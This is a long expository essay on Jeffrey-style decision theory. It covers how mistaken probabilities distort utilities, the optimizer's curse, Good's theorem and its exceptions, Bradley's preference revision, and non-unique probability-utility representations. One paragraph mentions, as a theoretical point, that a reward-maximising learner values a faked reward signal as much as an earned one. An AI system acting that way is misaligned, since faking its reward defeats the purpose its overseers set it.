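Suppose that a win gains him 35 dollars, a loss costs him 1 dollar, and his utility equals money. He is 99% confident that his chip is on 9 and gives the remaining 1% to its being on 6. By the averaging rule,

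U(the ball lands on 9) = 0.99 × 35 + 0.01 × (−1) = 34.64

U(the ball lands on 6) = 0.01 × 35 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.64

Since the chip is on 6, the true values are −1 and 35. He would have done better to leave the ball alone, because steering it reduced his chance of winning on a 37-pocket wheel from one in 37 to zero.

This player is mistaken about the utility of the event only because he did the right calculation with a wrong probability. Someone who knew only his utilities could work out that he is 99% confident, because 34.64 is 99% of the way from −1 to 35, but could not tell where the chip is.

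The dealer needed to know only the job applicant's prices to exploit her, but he could not exploit this player that way. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms defines coherence over time as freedom from a sure loss to someone who knows no more than the agent does. A croupier who has seen that the player's chip is not on 9 knows more than he does. She could charge him 99 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the chip is on 9, and keep the money. She would have lost a cent if the chip had been on 9, so she can be sure of a profit only because she has seen the table.

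An incoherent player may do better than a coherent one. Suppose another player in the same position is sure that his chip is on 6 or 9, but gives 6 a probability of 0.8 and 9 a probability of 0.1. A dealer could buy a one-dollar bet on each number from him for 90 cents in total and collect a dollar, so the player would lose 10 cents whichever number his chip is on. But he steers the ball to 6 and wins 35 dollars.

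De Finetti's argument from squared errors does not favour the coherent player either. It shows that the incoherent player could improve on 0.8 and 0.1 by switching to 0.85 and 0.15, which would lower his penalty from 0.05 to 0.045 if the chip is on 6, and from 1.45 to 1.445 if it is on 9. But the coherent player's 0.01 and 0.99 have a penalty of 1.96 if the chip is on 6. For any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is better, but many are far worse.

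### The size of the error

Let p be the agent's probability for A given E, and let p* be the correct probability, meaning either the one that matches the facts or the one that the agent's evidence supports. The player's chip was not on 9, so to match the facts, his probability for "my chip is on 9" should have been 0. His evidence might still have made 0.99 reasonable, for instance if the croupier had told him the chip was there. The calculation is the same for both standards, but we can blame him only for departing from his evidence.

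If the agent has the right utilities for the two parts, she values E at pU(E and A) + (1 − p)U(E and not-A), and the correct value has p* in place of p. Subtracting one from the other gives

Error in U(E) = (p − p*) × [U(E and A) − U(E and not-A)]

For the ball landing on 9, this is 0.99 × 36 = 35.64, which is the difference between 34.64 and −1. The job applicant thought the post had a 25% chance of becoming permanent. If the chance is really 5%, her error is 0.20 × 60 = 12, and the post is worth 23 instead of 35. Because P(E) does not appear in the formula, she may be badly wrong about how likely she is to take the post and still value taking it correctly.

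With more than two parts, the error is the sum of the terms (pi − pi*)U(Ei). Suppose the applicant values permanence within a year at 95, permanence later at 70 and lapsing at 20. She gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.75, but the correct probabilities are 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90. Her error is 0.08 × 95 + 0.07 × 70 − 0.15 × 20 = 9.5.

The error also has a simple upper limit. The applicant gives the two good parts a total of 0.15 too much probability and the bad part 0.15 too little. Moving probability between parts changes the average by at most the amount moved times the difference in utility between the best and worst parts. That difference is 75 here, so her error can't exceed 0.15 × 75 = 11.25. When the stakes are very high, even a small misplacement can produce a large error. If the best part is worth a billion more than the worst, an agent who misplaces one millionth of her probability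 may be wrong by as much as 1,000.

An error in p, however large, does no harm if the two parts are equally good, because the difference in brackets is then zero. The roulette player, for example, correctly values leaving the ball alone at about −0.03, because his chance of winning would be one in 37 whichever number his chip was on.

In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz says that an event has "uniform utility" if the agent does not care how it comes true. He imagines someone who cares about being free from pain and about being admired. This person values being in pain at 1 if he is admired and at −5 if he is not. If he thinks he has a 90% chance of being admired when in pain, he values being in pain at 0.4. If the chance is really 50%, the correct value is −2. Had he cared only about pain, being in pain would have had uniform utility, and his mistake about admiration would have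 made no difference.

### What a wrong choice costs

An error affects the agent's choice only if it changes which option looks best. Suppose the applicant values the post at 35 when it is really worth 23, and she has another offer that she values correctly. If the other offer is worth 50, she will accept it, and if it is worth 15, she will decline it, just as she would with accurate probabilities. If it is worth 30, she will decline it by mistake and lose 7.

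This loss equals the amount by which she overestimates the option she chooses, plus the amount by which she underestimates the best one, minus the amount by which her choice seemed better. For the applicant, this is 12 + 0 − 5 = 7. The roulette player overestimated 9 by 35.64 and underestimated 6 by 35.64, and 9 seemed better by 35.28, so he lost 36.

The apparent lead is never negative, because she chooses the option that looks best. So if none of her estimates is off by more than 10, she loses at most 20, however many options she has. She loses that much only if she overestimates one option and underestimates another. If she had overestimated both jobs by 12, she would have chosen correctly.

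### Errors over many steps

Suppose a plan has ten steps, all of which must succeed. The agent thinks each step has a 95% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, but the real chance is 90%. She gives the plan a probability of 0.95^10, or about 0.60, when the correct figure is 0.90^10, or about 0.35. If success is worth 100 and failure 0, she will prefer the plan to a certain 50 and end up about 15 worse off on average.

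The error grows because she averages utilities that already contain errors. With only the last step to go, she values her position at 95, but it is worth 90. One step earlier, she assigns a probability of 0.95 to reaching that position, so she values her current one at 0.95 × 95 = 90.25. The correct value is 0.9 × 90 = 81, so her error is now 9.25. Of this, 0.05 × 95 = 4.75 comes from the mistaken probability at this step, and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 comes from the mistaken value of the next position.

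| Steps | Estimated chance of success | Real chance | Estimate as a multiple of the real chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 0.077 | 0.005 | 15 |

The gap between the chance the agent believes she has and her real chance is widest at 13 steps, then narrows because both approach zero. The ratio between them keeps growing, which matters when the prize is large enough to make a small chance worth taking. At 50 steps, the agent thinks her chance is about 1 in 13, but it is really about 1 in 194.

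Errors in opposite directions largely cancel. If five of the ten steps have a 90% chance and the other five are certain, the plan succeeds with probability 0.59, almost exactly what she expected. Errors with a common cause are the dangerous ones. For example, an agent who trusts a careless builder will be too optimistic about every step the builder carries out.

### Choosing the option that looks best

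Even if an agent is as likely to overestimate an option as to underestimate it, she will tend to be disappointed by the one she chooses. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. Suppose two posts are each worth 40, and the applicant's estimate of each is equally likely to be 30 or 50. Both estimates are right on average. But she picks the post with the higher estimate, which is 50 in three of the four equally likely cases and 30 in the other, so it averages 45. On average, she gets 5 less than she expects.

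Smith and Winkler considered three options, with estimation errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. The effect weakens as the options' true values move apart, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. In *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007), they reported that with true values one unit apart, the highest estimate is too high by 0.54 on average, not 0.22 as the original paper stated because of a simulation error. The agent picks the best option 73% of the time. With true values three units apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The effect grows with the number of options, and with 30 equally good ones, the highest estimate is too high by about two standard deviations on average.

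The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the agent expects too much but does not necessarily choose badly. A job applicant loses nothing by choosing either of two equally good jobs. She can lose, however, if she knows more about some jobs than others. Suppose she knows that one job is worth 45, while the other is worth 40 but she is equally likely to estimate it at 30 or 50. Half the time she will overestimate the second job and choose it, even though it is worse.

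The blog post is mainly about plans in which chance determines the agent's situation and she then chooses between two options. If she values each situation at its higher estimate and averages over the situations, she overestimates the plan's value. Averaging does not remove the error, because she makes it in the same direction each time. If every situation offered two posts like the first pair, worth 40 each, a plan with a thousand situations would still seem worth about 45.

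A commenter on the blog post was puzzled at first because this seemed to violate the law of probability that the average of an agent's conditional expectations equals her overall expectation. It doesn't, because the estimates are measurements with random errors, not expectations. A coherent agent's utility for an option already takes these errors into account. Suppose the values of a certain kind of post follow a bell curve with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, and the errors in the applicant's estimates follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation. If she estimates a post at 60, she should value it at 50, halfway between her estimate and the average. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of adjustment.

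An agent who makes the adjustment with accurate probabilities will not be disappointed on average. Coherence removes the disappointment an agent can foresee, but not the disappointment that comes from being wrong about how much the options vary. If the applicant wrongly thinks that the posts vary with a standard deviation of 20, she will give her estimate too much weight, value the post at 56, and on average get 6 less than she expects.

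### Why free information looks good

The obvious way to correct a mistaken probability is to gather more evidence. According to Good's theorem, free information can't lower a coherent agent's expected utility if certain conditions hold. The agent with the red and blue tickets did not meet those conditions. Skyrms reports that Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version of the theorem in an unpublished manuscript in the 1920s.

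An agent is offered a gamble that pays 10 if A is true and −10 if it is not. She gives A a probability of 0.4, so accepting is worth 4 − 6 = −2 and she would decline without more information. Before deciding, she can take a free test that she thinks gives the right result 90% of the time, whether or not A is true.

She expects a positive result with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42, where 0.36 is the probability of a positive result with A true and 0.06 is the probability of one with A false. Accepting after a positive result therefore adds 0.36 × 10 − 0.06 × 10 = 3 to her expected utility. Accepting after a negative result would change it by 0.04 × 10 − 0.54 × 10 = −5, so she would decline. For her, taking the test and following its result has an expected utility of 3, compared with 0 for choosing now.

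The general proof has the same structure. Without the test, the agent must make one choice that covers both results. With the test, she can make the best choice for each result, so the total cannot be lower than with a single choice. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxation. A government that picks the best tax regime for each American state will do at least as well overall as one that must apply the same regime to the whole country.

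Every probability in this calculation is the agent's own, including the reliability of the test. Suppose the test is really no better than a coin toss. It is then positive half the time whether or not A is true, and the calculation changes:

| Policy | Expected utility if the test is 90% reliable | Expected utility if it is a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 3 − 5 = −2 | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| Always decline | 0 | 0 |
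| Accept only after a positive result | 3 + 0 = 3 | −1 + 0 = −1 |

The two numbers in each sum are the contributions of a positive and a negative result. The agent expects to gain 3 from the test, but she loses 1, because half the time it leads her to take a bad gamble. Good's theorem shows only that looking is better in expectation, by the probabilities the agent had beforehand. As Ahmed and Salow note, it does not guarantee that she will do better by looking.

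An unreliable test doesn't harm an agent who knows how unreliable it is. If she knew that this test was no better than a coin toss, she would ignore the result and decline the gamble. She can also overestimate a test somewhat and still benefit from it. If its real reliability is r, following it is worth 4r − 6(1 − r) = 10r − 6, which is positive when r is above 0.6. At a reliability of 0.7, she would gain 1 on average instead of the 3 she expected.

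An agent with mistaken probabilities may also undervalue good information. Suppose the roulette player can look at the table again before he steers the ball, and that this time he would read the number correctly. He would then win 35 for certain. Since he already values his plan at 34.64, he thinks the look is worth only 0.36. It is really worth 36, because he would win 35 instead of losing 1. He would take a free look but refuse to pay a dollar for one. If he were certain that his chip was on 9, he would think the look was worth nothing.

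### Coherent agents who refuse to look

Good's theorem depends on assumptions that can fail even for an agent with accurate probabilities. One is that making an observation doesn't affect what the agent can gain afterwards. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure that it is dry. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives the example of someone who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and could first find out who the novel's villain is. Knowing would spoil the novel, so she reasonably prefers not to find out. This doesn't break the averaging rule, because reading the novel with and without this knowledge are different events.

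Skyrms also assumes that the agent is certain she will update her probabilities correctly and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. The agent does not have to become certain of anything she observes. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extended the theorem to agents who use Jeffrey's method to revise probabilities on uncertain evidence.

Ahmed and Salow describe a less obvious exception, based on an example by Timothy Williamson. A clock has no markings, and its single hand points to one of 60 positions. The agent can tell the hand's position at a glance, to within one place either way. If the hand is at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so she thinks the number is probably even, though it is actually odd. If the number is even, she will conclude that it is probably odd. Suppose she can pay 60 cents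 for a bet that returns a dollar if the number is odd, or 60 cents for one that returns a dollar if it is even. Without looking, she would buy neither. If she looks, she will buy the losing bet, and she knows this in advance.

The case works only if she can't tell exactly what she has learned. If she knew that her evidence was "52, 53 or 54", she could infer that the hand was at 53. Some philosophers deny that anyone can have evidence without knowing what it is. Ahmed and Salow reply that their opponents then have to defend a disputed claim about perception, and that Good's theorem is therefore less obvious than it appears.

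Skyrms points out that the theorem also fails in Jeffrey's own theory when an act is evidence about a state it does not influence. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the agent may look inside the closed box before she chooses, and the predictor is just as accurate for people who look. Whatever she sees, she will prefer to take both boxes. Looking is therefore strong evidence that the closed box is empty, and it has a value of about 11,000 by Jeffrey's formula. Taking one box without looking has a value of 990,000, so she refuses to look even though looking is free. Skyrms argues that the theorem holds in causal decision theory when the agent applies that theory properly. Schwarz disagrees, and offers counterexamples in which a predictor anticipates whether the agent will look or what she would choose without looking.

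### Looking for reassurance

The reader who asked about the roulette player also worried that an agent who wants E to be true might look for evidence for E because it makes the agent happy, and avoid evidence against E because it makes the agent sad. The agent might even fake the evidence.

The averaging rule does not give an agent a reason to protect a pleasant belief from evidence, because the utility of E measures how good it would be for E to be true. "I believe that E is true" is a different event with its own utility. Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 1% chance of a fire tonight. A fire is worth −20 to him if his alarm wakes him and −100 if it does not, and a night without a fire is worth 0. When connected, his alarm always sounds in a fire and never otherwise. If he leaves it connected, the night has a utility of 0.01 × (−20) = −0.2. Disconnecting it ensures that he hears no alarm,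 but lowers the night's utility to 0.01 × (−100) = −1.

Silence from a connected fire alarm is good news, because it means there is no fire. Someone who disconnects the alarm cannot reassure himself with its silence as long as he knows he disconnected it, since the alarm would also be silent during a fire.

A coherent agent can't expect honest evidence to reassure him either. Skyrms shows that his present probability must equal the average of the probabilities he expects to have after learning something. In the gamble example, his probability for A has a 0.42 chance of rising to about 0.86 and a 0.58 chance of falling to about 0.07, which averages to 0.4, where he started. A test that is likely to raise his confidence a little must therefore carry some risk of lowering it a lot. Skyrms concludes that an agent cannot "get away with a deliberational strategy designed to generate good news".

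The averaging rule allows an agent to value peace of mind for its own sake, so the homeowner may prefer not to hear about small risks if he cares enough about sleeping soundly. The reader's worry applies more directly to an agent that cares only about what it observes. Demski noted that standard reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to maximise a reward signal, is incompatible with preferences that depend on more than the program's observations. If the program's utility depends only on the signal, a faked signal has the same utility as an earned one.

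A homeowner who cares only about fires can still fool himself by accident. If he unknowingly disconnects his fire alarm while repairing a lamp and is certain that it still works, he will treat its silence as proof that there is no fire. He will sleep as soundly as if he had faked the evidence on purpose, and he will see no reason to check the alarm.

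## When the error is found, is it the beliefs or the values that change?

If an agent revises only her probability for A, the differences in utility between events that settle whether A is true stay the same. She has to recalculate the weighted averages only for events that leave A open. But when her probabilities and utilities conflict, she can't tell from coherence alone whether a probability or a utility is wrong. An observer who sees only her preferences may not be able to tell either, because different combinations of probabilities and utilities can produce the same preferences.

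### Correcting one probability

In *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Bradley (2007) describes a guest with hay fever who is going to a friend's house for lunch. The friend sometimes serves lunch outside, whatever the pollen count. The guest likes eating outside when the count is low, but he expects it to be high, so he hopes to eat inside. When the count turns out to be much lower than expected, he hopes to eat outside.

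Suppose that eating outside is worth 10 to him when there is little pollen and −10 when there is a lot, and that eating inside is worth 0 either way. At first he gives low pollen a probability of 0.2, so eating outside has a utility of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−10) = −6. A forecast then raises the probability to 0.8, and the utility of eating outside rises to 6. He still values eating outside at 10 in low pollen and −10 in high pollen, and only the probabilities that weight those values have changed.

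In general, if an agent revises her probability for A, and Q stands for her new probabilities, the new utility of an event X is

new U(X) = Q(A|X)U(X and A) + Q(not-A|X)U(X and not-A)

If X settles whether A is true, one weight is 1 and the other is 0, so U(X) stays the same. If X leaves A open, U(X) moves towards the utility of the part that has become more probable. For example, when the roulette player learns that his chip is on 6, he raises his utility for the ball landing on 6 to 35, but he still values a win at 35 and a loss at −1.

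The forecast did not make the guest certain about the pollen. Jeffrey devised a rule for evidence of this kind, which gives the new probability of any other event B:

Q(B) = P(B|A)Q(A) + P(B|not-A)Q(not-A)

Suppose the friend opens his windows with probability 0.9 if there is little pollen and 0.4 if there is a lot. Before the forecast, the guest's probability for open windows was 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. After the forecast, it is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Low pollen's share of that probability rises from 0.18/0.5 = 36% to 0.72/0.8 = 90%. To re-average the utility of "the windows are open", the guest should therefore give low pollen a weight of 0.9, not its overall probability of 0.8.

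Jeffrey's rule assumes that the forecast does not change the guest's probabilities conditional on low pollen or on high pollen. This condition is called rigidity. Bradley points out that rigidity may fail when the way someone learns a fact has effects of its own, as when someone discovers a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it. According to *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, Jeffrey himself denied that rigidity holds in general.

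Sometimes the error is in a conditional probability. Bradley was told that a magpie with young in its nest may dive-bomb anyone who disturbs it. This raised his probability that a magpie would attack if it had young, but gave him no reason to change his probability that it had young. Similarly, if the job applicant learns that posts like hers seldom become permanent, she should lower P(A|E). Her utility for taking the post then falls, but her utilities for the post becoming permanent, for it lapsing and for turning it down stay the same.

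The guest can undo his revision if the forecasters withdraw their forecast. Once he returns his probability of low pollen to 0.2, the utility of eating outside is −6 again. Bradley shows that such revisions are reversible as long as no probability falls to zero. If the guest had become certain of low pollen, he would no longer have any probabilities conditional on high pollen to restore.

### Where to put the zero

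In Bradley's version of the formula, utilities seem to change even for events that settle whether A is true, because he gives a certainty, such as "there is either a little pollen or a lot", a utility of zero. Learning something the agent already knows is neither good nor bad news.

Suppose the guest thinks he is equally likely to eat inside or outside. On the original scale, a certainty is worth −3 before the forecast and 3 after it. To make a certainty worth zero both before and after, he must add 3 to all his earlier utilities and subtract 3 from all his later ones.

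| Event | Original scale, before | Original scale, after | Certainty at zero, before | Certainty at zero, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside, low pollen | 10 | 10 | 13 | 7 |
| Outside, high pollen | −10 | −10 | −7 | −13 |
| Inside | 0 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Outside | −6 | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| A certainty | −3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

With certainty at zero, eating outside in low pollen falls from 13 to 7. The guest does not enjoy it any less, but he now expects a better lunch, so learning that he will get a good one is less of an improvement on what he expected. For a partition A1, A2 and so on, the formula is

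new U(X) = Q(A1|X)U(X and A1) + Q(A2|X)U(X and A2) + … − k

where k measures how much the agent's prospects have improved, and is 6 in this example. Because k is the same for every event, it doesn't affect the ranking of events or the differences between them.

Joyce prefers to let the utility of a certainty vary. An agent acts to improve her situation, and a scale that returns to zero after every change cannot show whether she has succeeded. The original scale seems better for following an agent over time, but both scales rank her options the same way at any given moment.

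Bradley also uses zero for certainty when he defines conditional desirability, the utility of X on the supposition that A is true:

U(X|A) = U(X and A) − U(A)

Suppose sunshine is worth 4 and a picnic in the sun is worth 12. A picnic is then worth 8 on the supposition that it will be sunny. If someone valued it at 6 on that supposition, a dealer could buy the sunshine and the picnic from her separately for 4 + 6 = 10 and sell them back together for 12. Bradley admits this argument is rough, since people cannot easily trade in such things.

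Conditional desirability describes what the agent wants now. The paper *Conditional desirability* distinguishes it from the attitude she would acquire on learning that the condition holds. For example, a dinner guest may prefer to bring white wine if the hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. If he phones and learns that they are serving fish, he should prefer white, as he already did on that supposition. But the phone call might annoy him so much that he no longer wants to bring any wine.

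Bradley's definition gives every event a utility of zero on the supposition that it is true. Schwarz defines the utility of X given A as U(X and A), so an event keeps its utility when the agent supposes it true. Philosophers call this the Invariance assumption. Stefánsson, in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, notes its role in David Lewis's argument against the thesis that a rational agent desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be desirable. According to Schwarz, Stefánsson considers the assumption inconsistent with Jeffrey's theory. Schwarz replies that it follows from the theory if the agent's basic values stay the same. His derivation is correct on the original scale, where the guest's 10 remains 10. The assumption fails if the agent resets the utility of certainty to zero after each change, so an argument that relies on it must use one scale throughout.

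### Deciding what to repair

The guest knew what to correct because he had a forecast about pollen. An agent who notices only that her numbers conflict has less information about which one to correct. The job applicant valued taking the post at 60, when her other numbers implied 35. She could satisfy the averaging rule by changing the utility of the whole or of a part, or by raising her probability of permanence from one quarter to two thirds.

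Raising the probability just to keep the 60 would be wishful thinking. Suppose a second applicant has the same evidence about the employer but dreads a permanent post, valuing permanence at 20 and lapsing at 80. If he insisted on valuing the post at 75, he would have to give permanence a probability of one twelfth. The two applicants' probabilities, two thirds and one twelfth, would then differ because they want different things.

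But the first applicant's 60 may reflect evidence that she left out of her probability. Perhaps the post seems so attractive because the staff told her that the managers like to keep people on. She should then raise her probability of permanence because of what the staff said, not because she wants to keep the 60. If she told the second applicant this, he would have the same reason to raise his probability.

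Evidence constrains her utilities for the parts less directly. It can show that 20 is the wrong utility for lapsing if that number depends on a mistaken belief about how long she would take to find another job. If the number depends only on how much she minds being out of work, she has to decide by reflection whether it is right. Bradley likewise treats preference change as a matter of judgement, not as the mechanical result of combining information with fixed desires.

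*Preference change and conservatism* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2013) compares Bradley's model with one by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Both models describe how an agent should adjust the rest of its preferences to keep them consistent after some have changed. People often read such models as advice. Grüne-Yanoff objects that Bradley's model is unrealistic and leaves out an important way that preferences change.

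The applicant may also need time to decide. Bradley (2009), in *Revising incomplete attitudes*, represents an undecided agent by the set of probability and utility functions that she regards as permissible. If the applicant keeps her utilities of 80 and 20 but allows any probability of permanence from 0.2 to 0.5, the post may be worth anything from 32 to 50, which is enough to reject 60. She can then make up her mind, without changing it, by narrowing the range as she thinks further.

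### One ranking, many probabilities

The applicant knows her own probabilities, but an observer who sees only how she ranks events may be unable to work them out. Suppose an agent thinks that either a good event worth 1 or a bad event worth −1 will happen, each with probability 0.5. The observer could also describe her as giving the good event a probability of 0.75 and a utility of 2/3, and the bad event a probability of 0.25 and a utility of −2. The certainty that one or the other will happen is worth 0 on both descriptions, because 0.75 × 2/3 − 0.25 × 2 = 0, just as 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. Both descriptions also imply the same ranking of all other events made up of parts of these two.

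The general way to redescribe an agent uses four numbers, a, b, c and d:

P'(E) = P(E)[cU(E) + d]

U'(E) = [aU(E) + b]/[cU(E) + d]

In the example, a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1. The numbers must satisfy three conditions:

- cU(E) + d is positive for every event E that the agent ranks, so that its new probability is positive.
- cU(E) + d equals 1 when E is a certainty, so that the new probabilities add up to one.
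- ad − bc is positive, so that events with higher old utilities also have higher new ones.

The new numbers obey the averaging rule because P' and the product P'U' both add up over incompatible events. They do so because P' equals cV + dP and P'U' equals aV + bP, where V stands for PU as before, and both V and P add up over incompatible events.

Samet and Schmeidler describe such differences in terms of optimism and contentment. Eve, who has submitted a paper to a journal, might think rejection, revision and acceptance are equally likely, and value them at 0, 1/2 and 1. Or she might give them probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and value them at 0, 3/4 and 1. The second Eve is more optimistic, and also more content, because she sees less difference between revision and acceptance. Both Eves are indifferent between "revision" and "either acceptance or rejection", because each values revision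 at the probability she would give acceptance if revision were ruled out, which is 1/2 for the first Eve and 3/4 for the second.

An observer can still learn something about probabilities from preferences. Since cU(E) + d is the same for any two events with equal utility, no redescription can change how probable one is relative to the other. If the observer knows that the roulette player cares only about winning, the player's preference for 9 shows that the player thinks 9 is more likely than 6 to win. The observer can't tell exactly how confident the player is, because that depends on how probable a win is relative to a loss.

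### Events as arrows

Vladimir Nesov, Scott Garrabrant and Demski developed a picture that makes these redescriptions easier to understand. Each event is an arrow from a fixed point, going P(E) to the right and V(E) up. The arrow's slope is the event's utility, so a higher slope means a better event, with downward slopes counted as negative. Placing one arrow at the tip of another combines two incompatible events.

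In the earlier example, the good event is an arrow going 0.5 right and 0.5 up, and the bad event is an arrow going 0.5 right and 0.5 down. Redescribing the agent slides the tip of the first arrow right to 0.75 and the tip of the second left to 0.25. Other redescriptions stretch or rotate the whole picture. All keep the arrows in the same order of steepness, as long as they do not flip the picture and every arrow still points to the right. According to Samet and Schmeidler, the logician Kurt Gödel suggested this linear structure to Jeffrey.

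A redescription can even change whether an act is evidence about the world. Suppose a traveller will go left or right, and each road is equally likely to be the better one. If the left road is better, going left is worth 1 and going right −1. If the right road is better, going right is worth 0.5 and going left −0.5. Her choice is not evidence about which road is better, and each of the four combinations has probability 0.25. With the same a, b, c and d as before, the probability that the left road is better becomes 2/3 given that she goes left and 2/7 given that she goes right. She still prefers going left. We therefore cannot tell from her ranking of events whether she regards her choice as evidence, which is what matters in Newcomb's problem.

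A wider range of utilities leaves less room for redescription. Suppose a certainty is worth 0, so d = 1. If the agent's utilities range from −1 to 1, c can be any number between −1 and 1. If they range from −100 to 100, c must be between −0.01 and 0.01, and the probability of an event worth 1 can change by at most a hundredth of its value. If utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, c must be 0 and the probabilities cannot change at all. In his notes for the symposium on *The Logic of Decision*, Bolker called this "classic uniqueness" and the other kind "weird".

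Bradley assumes unbounded utilities to avoid this complication. London and Mohseni say that Bolker's theorem fixes everything about probability and utility except their scales, which is too strong if utilities are bounded. But unbounded utilities cause trouble with infinite partitions, which is a serious drawback to assuming them just to make an agent's probabilities unique.

### Adding judgements of confidence

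Samet and Schmeidler obtain unique probabilities from preferences by considering several acts. Suppose one act pays a prize if a coin lands heads and another pays it if the coin lands tails. An observer who describes the agent as optimistic might say she gives heads a probability of 0.75 under the first act and 0.25 under the second. If her probabilities and utilities are the same under both acts, both descriptions are wrong, and only 0.5 fits. But the method requires the agent to rank events under many acts, and Jeffrey wanted to avoid asking her about acts she considers impossible.

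Joyce's solution is to add a second ranking, which orders events by how confident the agent is that they are true. If she is equally confident of the good event and the bad one, she cannot have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The two rankings must also fit together. Suppose A and B are equally good, C and D are equally bad, and she is equally confident of C and D. If A and C are incompatible, and so are B and D, she must prefer "A or C" to "B or D" exactly when she is more confident of A than of B. Joyce proves that if the rankings meet all his conditions, the agent's probabilities are unique, and her utilities are unique apart from the choice of unit and zero.

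A ranking by confidence can determine exact probabilities if it contains enough comparisons. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* gives an example with four possibilities. If someone is as confident of one as of the other three together, and equally confident of each of those three, the probabilities must be 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. With only two possibilities, being more confident of one than of the other shows only that its probability is above 1/2. The paper argues that in some such cases, the relation between confidence and preference is part of what gives the ratios of probabilities their meaning. For example, the applicant may know only that she is more confident that the post will lapse than that it will become permanent. If she values a lapse at 20, permanence at 80 and the post itself at 35, her probability of permanence must be 1/4.

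This does not make confidence a kind of preference. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* points out that Savage's theorem yields a single probability function but does not show that this function measures how confident the agent is, so an observer needs some further reason to think that it does.

### Is there anything more to find?

One response is that probability and utility are two aspects of an agent's preferences, and neither is more objective than the other. If two descriptions fit all her preferences, then on this view there is no fact about which is correct, and it makes no sense to ask whether Eve is both optimistic and content or neither.

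Watching an agent learn would not settle the question either. Suppose she sees evidence that is four times as likely given the good event as given the bad one. Her probability for the good event rises from 0.5 to 0.8 on the first description and from 0.75 to 12/13, or about 0.92, on the second. The two descriptions still imply the same preferences, because the evidence multiplies the odds by four in both.

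But this view makes it hard to say when an agent is mistaken. If the good event happens in half of all similar cases, a probability of 0.5 matches the facts and 0.75 is too high. Someone who thinks both descriptions are equally correct can't say whether the agent is overconfident. People can also say how confident they are. For example, the guest with hay fever can say the forecast changed his mind about the pollen and not about eating outside. Such statements may be unreliable, but they are evidence about beliefs that a ranking of events leaves out.

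### When the parts change

An agent may also revise her utility for a part without changing her beliefs. Suppose the applicant decides that she cares less about job security and lowers her utility for permanence from 80 to 60. If her reasons have nothing to do with when the post becomes permanent, Bradley's method lowers the utility of every event within permanence by 20. Permanence within a year falls from 95 to 75, and permanence later falls from 70 to 50. The probability of permanence is still one quarter, so the utility of the post is now 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 20 = 30.

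She may also notice parts she had not considered. London and Mohseni give the example of an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. At first each thinks that the more one of them gets, the less is left for the other. They then realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker the rind, so both can get most of what they want.

London and Mohseni assume that an agent's present utility for an act equals the utility she expects it to have after she has considered it in more detail. Suppose the applicant values taking the post at 35 and then realises that she could choose between two teams. She expects one team to turn out to be worth 50 and the other 20, but she doesn't yet know which. If she would be equally likely to join either team without further thought, the average is 35, as the assumption requires. If she thinks about the teams first, she can choose the better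 one and get 50. Thinking is therefore worth 15 to her, minus the value of the time and effort it takes.

According to the theorem, thinking further about the act an agent currently ranks highest always has positive expected value, ignoring the time and effort it takes, provided she thinks the parts may differ in value and can choose between them. The gain comes from this choice, so the applicant would not gain in the same way by distinguishing permanence from lapsing, because she cannot choose which happens. As with Good's theorem about free information, the result depends on the agent's own expectations, and she will have wasted her time if the two teams are in fact identical.

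London and Mohseni regard this as learning about values rather than about the world. In practice the two are hard to separate. If the applicant concludes that she would enjoy research more than sales, she may have clarified what she wants or corrected a belief about what the work is like. The averaging rule represents either change as a new utility for one part.

An agent may instead discover a possibility that was missing from her partition. Suppose the applicant realises that the employer might merge her post with another. She gives this a probability of 0.1 and a utility of 50. A common proposal, sometimes called reverse Bayesianism, is that she should keep the ratios between her old probabilities. The probabilities that the post becomes permanent or lapses then fall from 0.25 and 0.75 to 0.225 and 0.675, and the utility of taking the post is 0.225 × 80 + 0.675 × 20 + 0.1 × 50 = 36.5.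 Her old utility of 35 was calculated correctly, and it is still her utility for taking the post and having it either become permanent or lapse.

Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, covers both kinds of discovery. In one of his examples, a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island may overlook the possibility of a tsunami, or may consider a tsunami without distinguishing the directions it could come from. Dietrich gives conditions on preferences under which, when the planner's awareness changes, the probabilities of unaffected events keep their ratios and the utilities of unaffected outcomes change only in their unit and zero, if at all. For example, utilities of 20, 50 and 80 could become 30, 45 and 60, but the middle one must stay halfway between the other two.

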